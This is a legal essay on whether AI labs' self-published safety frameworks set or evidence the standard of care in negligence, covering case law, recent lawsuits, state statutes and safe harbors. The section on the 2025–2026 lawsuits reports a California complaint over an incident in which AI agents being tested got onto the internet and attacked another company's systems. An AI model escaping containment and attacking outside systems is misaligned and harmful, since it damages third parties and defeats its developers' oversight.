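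An industry custom can become less demanding, because it depends on what most firms do at the time. Once most labs have dropped a precaution, a plaintiff can no longer argue that the defendant departed from common practice by omitting it. The labs could still be liable, since a court can find that a whole industry is too lax. The abandoned commitments may also help a plaintiff show that the industry knew of the danger and thought the precaution feasible. The labs could reply that they had learned the precaution was useless or badly designed, which may sometimes be true. A jury would more readily believe this from a company that had explained the change when it made it.

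### A hypothetical safety test

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test reduces the expected loss by (0.02 − 0.01) × $500 million = $5 million. That is more than the test costs, so a lab that skips it is negligent under the Hand formula. The test is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points ($2 million ÷ $500 million).

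If five of six labs run a safety test, the sixth is in a weak position even if nobody can estimate the probability of harm well, because its competitors evidently think the test is worth paying for. The sixth lab can still try to show that a different precaution it took worked just as well, or that the others ran the test mainly for publicity.

But custom does not help the plaintiff prove causation. With the test, the chance of the loss would still have been 1 percent, so half of the losses that happen without the test would have happened anyway. On these figures alone, the probability that skipping the test caused the loss is 50 percent, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The plaintiff would need more specific evidence, for example that the test would have revealed the flaw that caused this accident.

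If none of the six labs runs the test, the costs and benefits don't change, and skipping it is still negligent under the formula. But the plaintiff has to prove the reduction in risk without pointing to a competitor that runs the test, and the defendant's experts can say that nobody in the field thought it necessary. The ties between researchers and labs would matter most here, because the plaintiff has to find a qualified expert willing to say that the entire industry was careless.

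Suppose that all six labs run a weak version of the test, which costs $200,000 and lowers the risk only to 1.9 percent. The weak version saves $500,000 in expectation, so it is worth running. Every lab follows the custom and can truthfully mention the test in its framework. Yet the full test would cost only $1.8 million more and save another $4.5 million in expectation, so a jury could find all six negligent. Under the strong claim that frameworks set the standard of care, none would be negligent. Of the three variations, this one is probably closest to the industry's current practice, since the frameworks address many of the same subjects but often commit the labs to little on them.

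### Harm that careful labs cause

Even the full test leaves a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss. If that loss occurs despite the lab's reasonable care, the victims cannot recover damages for negligence. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors strict liability, objects in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. A better industry custom would not meet this objection, because a lab that followed it would still impose $5 million of expected losses on other people. Strict liability would make the lab pay for the loss if it occurred, which would give the lab a reason to look for precautions that no competitor has adopted.

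Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence rests partly on the benefits that developers create for others. Suppose the lab expects to earn $4 million from the model and the public would gain another $50 million that the lab cannot charge for. If the lab had to pay for the remaining $5 million of expected harm, it would lose money by releasing the model, even though releasing it would leave society $49 million better off. A negligence rule would let the lab release the model once it had taken reasonable care.

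Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the plaintiff could reach a jury without other evidence of breach. Plaintiffs would then no longer need to prove a custom to get that far, and developers might instead rely on custom to persuade jurors that they had been careful.

These arguments are a stronger reply to Weil on incentives than on compensation. Ramakrishnan concentrates on preventing harm and preserving social benefits, and mostly sets aside fairness between the injured person and the developer. People injured by a careful lab would still receive no compensation. Strict liability would not fully protect them either, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its resources, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. For harms on that scale, both they and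 Ramakrishnan want regulation that applies before an accident.

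## When a lab's own framework is used for or against it

A plaintiff who cannot prove an industry custom may still be able to use the defendant's own framework as an internal policy, a rule the firm sets for itself. A custom suggests that a precaution is worth its cost, because many firms pay for it. An internal policy can show that one firm had noticed a danger and believed it could do something about it. If a lab publishes a plan to block requests for help with weapons, it can hardly argue later that nobody foresaw such requests. It can still argue that it had chosen to do more than the law required.

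### Breaking one's own rule

In September 2017, Michael Saunders took his sailboat through a side channel of the Grand River in Michigan. Its thirty-foot mast hit a power line about twenty-eight feet above the water, and he was badly burned. Consumers Energy had built the line in 1940. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Company* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan considered two policies that the company had adopted after building it. One required markers or lights on lines of this kind, but the company had put up no warnings. The other called for a clearance of at least 40.8 feet.

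An engineer for the utility testified that its policies did not apply to older lines. The judge replied that neither policy contained that limit, and that a prudent utility would have checked its existing lines against the new rules anyway. He treated the utility's failure even to consider doing so as evidence that it had breached its duty of care, but noted that violating internal standards is not decisive. He also found that the line violated an industry code and that the utility had failed to warn boaters, so it is hard to tell how much the policies contributed to his decision. His reasoning could matter to AI labs, which often revise their frameworks. A lab that tightens its rules while still selling an older model may have to consider whether that model meets them.

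*Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006) was a criminal case, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied the same negligence standard as in tort. A dump truck had backed over a police officer directing traffic at a paving site. The trucking company's safety manual required a back-up alarm on every truck, although no statute did. This truck's alarm had been missing for at least two weeks, and the driver had reported it every day. The court upheld the company's conviction for vehicular homicide by four votes to three. It held that when an employee breaks an employer's rule meant to protect other people, the violation is evidence of negligence.

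The three dissenters answered that such a violation is not conclusive, and that the company's real policy was looser than its manual. Drivers reported that alarms were missing and kept driving, and the witnesses had never heard of the company taking a truck off the road for a missing alarm. A lab could make a similar argument if its staff had always treated a testing deadline in the framework as a target. But the lab would then be admitting that its published framework did not describe what it did.

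In Massachusetts civil courts, too, either party may offer safety rules as evidence of appropriate care, and a violation is evidence of negligence but not conclusive proof, according to the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025). The Michigan Supreme Court was more cautious in a 2022 malpractice case, holding that a medical provider's internal rules cannot establish the standard of care. Jurors may hear about those rules only if the judge explains that they do not set the standard.

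New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that a company's internal rule cannot be a basis for liability if it demands more than ordinary care. The usual justification is that firms would stop setting ambitious rules if every lapse counted against them. But a court has to know what ordinary care requires before it can decide whether a rule exceeds it. Suppose a lab's framework calls for two outside reviews before each release, and the lab releases a model after one. In New York, the lab would argue that one review was reasonable and that the second was more than ordinary care required. To answer, the plaintiff would need an expert or evidence of what competitors do, which is the kind of proof the internal policy was supposed to replace.

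A lab that followed its framework can offer that as evidence of care, but jurors may give it little credit if the framework was easy to follow. Compliance may help more against punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts generally refuse punitive damages against defendants that complied with safety standards. But most of those standards came from outside bodies, and a framework the lab wrote itself would probably carry less weight.

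Federal courts and most states do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant adopted after the injury. A lab can therefore tighten its framework after an accident without giving the plaintiff evidence of negligence. But if the lab denies that the new precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use the change to show that it was.

### Promises as a source of duty

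Evidence of breach is useless if the lab owed the victim no duty of care, which is a real possibility when a third party misused the model. The doctrine of voluntary undertaking offers a way around this. Its standard statement is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third party. If that third party suffers physical harm because of careless performance, the provider is liable in any of three situations:

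- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the provider had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party;
- the harm occurred because the other person or the third party relied on the undertaking.

Farmers who had not used Syngenta's seed tried this argument against the company, which had sold genetically modified corn seed before China approved the trait for import. China then rejected American corn, and prices fell. The farmers argued that Syngenta had voluntarily undertaken to follow an industry policy on launching new genetically modified products. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected that theory in *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017) because Kansas applies section 324A only to physical harm, and the farmers had lost only money.

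By agreeing to the policy, Syngenta had promised to manage its launches to avoid disrupting trade. The judge still treated that promise as some evidence that the company believed a limited launch could work. Together with an expert's opinion and other evidence, it was enough to let a jury decide whether a limited launch would have prevented the losses. A victim of an AI system might likewise fail to establish that a lab's framework creates a legal duty, but still use the framework to show that a safeguard could have worked.

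The same ruling limits how a plaintiff can use a false safety claim. The farmers wanted to present Syngenta's alleged misrepresentations as part of its careless conduct. The judge refused because liability for false statements has special requirements, which the farmers could not avoid by pleading ordinary negligence. A lab's failure to run a promised test can thus support a negligence claim, but the misleading promise may require a different claim. Not every court separates the two so strictly. According to Hurwitz and Lu, a federal court in Maryland let an expert testify, on both negligence and warranty, that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it.

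A bystander injured by an AI model would have the physical harm that the farmers lacked, but would struggle to meet the rest of section 324A. A lab that publishes a framework is mostly describing how it will run its own business, and is not obviously providing a service to anyone. Few bystanders will have read the framework, let alone relied on it. The bystander could argue that skipping a promised test increased the risk, but courts often ask whether the defendant made the danger worse than it would have been without the promise, and a lab that skips a promised test usually has not. The argument is stronger if the promise led someone else to drop a precaution, as when a hospital stops screening a model's output because the developer promised to do so.

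Ramakrishnan suggests that governments' reliance on developers' promises could substitute for reliance by victims. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against producing models that behave in seriously harmful ways. Governments obtained those promises partly to protect potential victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. Courts could therefore bar developers from denying that they owe the public a duty to take such care. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this would extend the usual doctrine, because an individual victim would find it hard to prove reliance. He compares the extension to the growth of products liability, which began partly with sellers' implied promises to their customers and came to protect the general public.

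His proposal concerns AI agents whose conduct, such as fraud, would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. It would therefore cover some of the financial losses that section 324A excludes in Kansas. But a court would have to accept that officials relied on the promises, and that their reliance can substitute for the victim's. A developer could reply that legislatures had other reasons not to act.

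### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Plaintiffs have begun to quote the labs' own words and plans, but two of the most prominent recent suits do not allege negligence. The California Attorney General pleads unfair competition and public nuisance in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in November 2026. The suit followed an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked another company's systems. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

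California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI breached a duty of care to a particular victim. The state wants court orders and civil penalties, not compensation for an injured person. A win for the state would therefore not establish the standard of care in negligence, though the case could bring out documents that later plaintiffs would use.

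In the other November suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They plead only unfair competition and ask for an injunction. Their complaint opens with the companies' own warnings, including Sam Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

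In a negligence case, such warnings would help prove that the harm was foreseeable and potentially enormous (*P* and *L* in the Hand formula), but they would not identify the precaution the company should have taken. The nonprofits also allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. That supports their request for an injunction, but it would complicate a negligence claim. If no safeguard works, the only precaution left is not to build or release the model, and the jury would have to weigh the risk against all the model's benefits.

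The chatbot injury suits are closer to the argument about frameworks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of a teenager who died by suicide pleads negligence, among other claims. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. A December 2025 complaint, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short.

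If the plaintiffs can prove this, the shortened testing would resemble the missing alarm in *Todesca*, because OpenAI would have decided how much testing the model needed and then done less. A testing plan can be evidence even though the published frameworks largely ignore suicide. OpenAI could answer that the original schedule allowed more testing than reasonable care required. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the missing weeks mattered, for instance that longer testing would probably have revealed how the model responded to suicidal users.

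### Statutes that require a framework

A statute can turn a lab's promise into a legal obligation. In *Saunders*, the judge treated the utility's internal policies only as evidence, but he also found the utility liable for negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach. A 1940 federal permit had required a clearance of at least eighty feet, and building a lower line without permission violated a federal statute on navigable waters. The permit applied only to this company's line, but it carried more legal weight than an industry-wide code.

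California's SB 53 may do something similar for frontier AI. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the statute. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. An injured person can't sue under SB 53 but might cite the violation in an ordinary negligence suit. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violates a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

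A plaintiff would face several obstacles. A court might conclude that the legislature gave enforcement to the Attorney General to keep the statute out of private suits. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Victims of a large AI-enabled cyberattack might be among the people the statute was meant to protect, but the family in *Raine* probably would not be. The violation must also have caused the injury, so publishing a framework late would rarely be enough.

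SB 53 also lets each developer write most of its own obligation. A developer that has promised only to consider a precaution can comply by considering it. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The statute therefore makes it more serious to break a commitment but doesn't ensure that the commitment was adequate. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which partly fills the gap that the *Syngenta* ruling left.

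New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to implement written safety protocols against "critical harm." The version the legislature passed in 2025 left enforcement to the state's attorney general and created no private right to sue. Ramakrishnan notes that both statutes cover some AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. How a violation affects a private suit will depend on the state. In Massachusetts, for example, breaking a safety regulation is only some evidence of negligence.

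California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it listed factors for deciding whether they had. These included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", which is almost exactly the weak claim that frameworks are evidence for a jury to weigh.

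### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a defendant from liability if the defendant met stated conditions, and can bring the law much closer to the strong claim that frameworks set the standard of care. Safe harbors in other industries vary in strength. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Michigan statute that presumes a manufacturer is not liable if its product met relevant federal standards, but lets the plaintiff rebut the presumption. Texas has a similar rule for vehicles, which a plaintiff can overcome by showing that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan also gave drug makers much stronger protection until the legislature repealed it in 2023. With a few exceptions, the maker of a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration was not liable.

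In all three examples, a government agency had set the standard or approved the product. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed that private bodies do this for frontier AI. The government would authorize and oversee these bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse its models. But if the certifiers compete for developers' business, they may be tempted to offer easy terms, and the government would have to detect this before an accident revealed it.

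Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the largest accidents. Publishing a protocol is much easier than satisfying an outside reviewer, so a developer with a weak protocol could have received the same immunity as one with a strong protocol.

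An immunity of this kind is worse for victims than the strong claim, because if a framework set the standard of care, they could still win by proving that the lab had broken it. A rebuttable presumption would preserve more of negligence law than an immunity, because a victim could try to show that following the framework was not enough. It would also give developers less of the certainty that they mainly want from a safe harbor.

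### Whether liability discourages disclosure

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that few outsiders understand. A test that reveals a danger can later prove that the developer knew about it. Because society depends heavily on developers to find these dangers, he considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.

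The objection also applies to how frameworks are worded. If breaking a specific promise is evidence of negligence, a careful lawyer will tell a lab to promise less, or to write that it "may consider" a safeguard. The most open labs would then give plaintiffs the most material. The vague and weakened commitments in existing frameworks fit this prediction, but competition and honest changes of mind could explain them equally well.

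Saying little has legal risks too. In *Saunders*, the judge found it "peculiar" that the utility had no records about whether its line met the industry code when it was built. The utility had also failed to assess the line, and he counted that failure against the utility. A lab without a serious framework would also have less evidence of care to show a jury. Ramakrishnan himself observes that negligence suits can reveal information, because plaintiffs have reason to investigate how a company made its decisions. Under his malfunction proposal, plaintiffs could reach a jury without the lab's documents, so silence would be less useful to the lab. But these pressures mostly operate after someone has been hurt, and the most important tests are those a lab runs before releasing a model.

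Legislatures can require disclosure instead of relying on developers to volunteer it. SB 53 already makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state. A legislature could go further by specifying which dangers developers must test for and having outsiders check the results. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by not testing for those dangers. Ramakrishnan wants advance regulation of this kind, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate risks properly.

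A legislature could also reward candor by making a safe harbor depend on precise commitments and outside audits, or by barring plaintiffs from using a developer's voluntary risk reports to prove negligence. The second option could deprive injured people of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect the report itself but still let plaintiffs prove the underlying facts in other ways. Developers would then have less reason to avoid writing down what they find, and they would remain liable for ignoring it.
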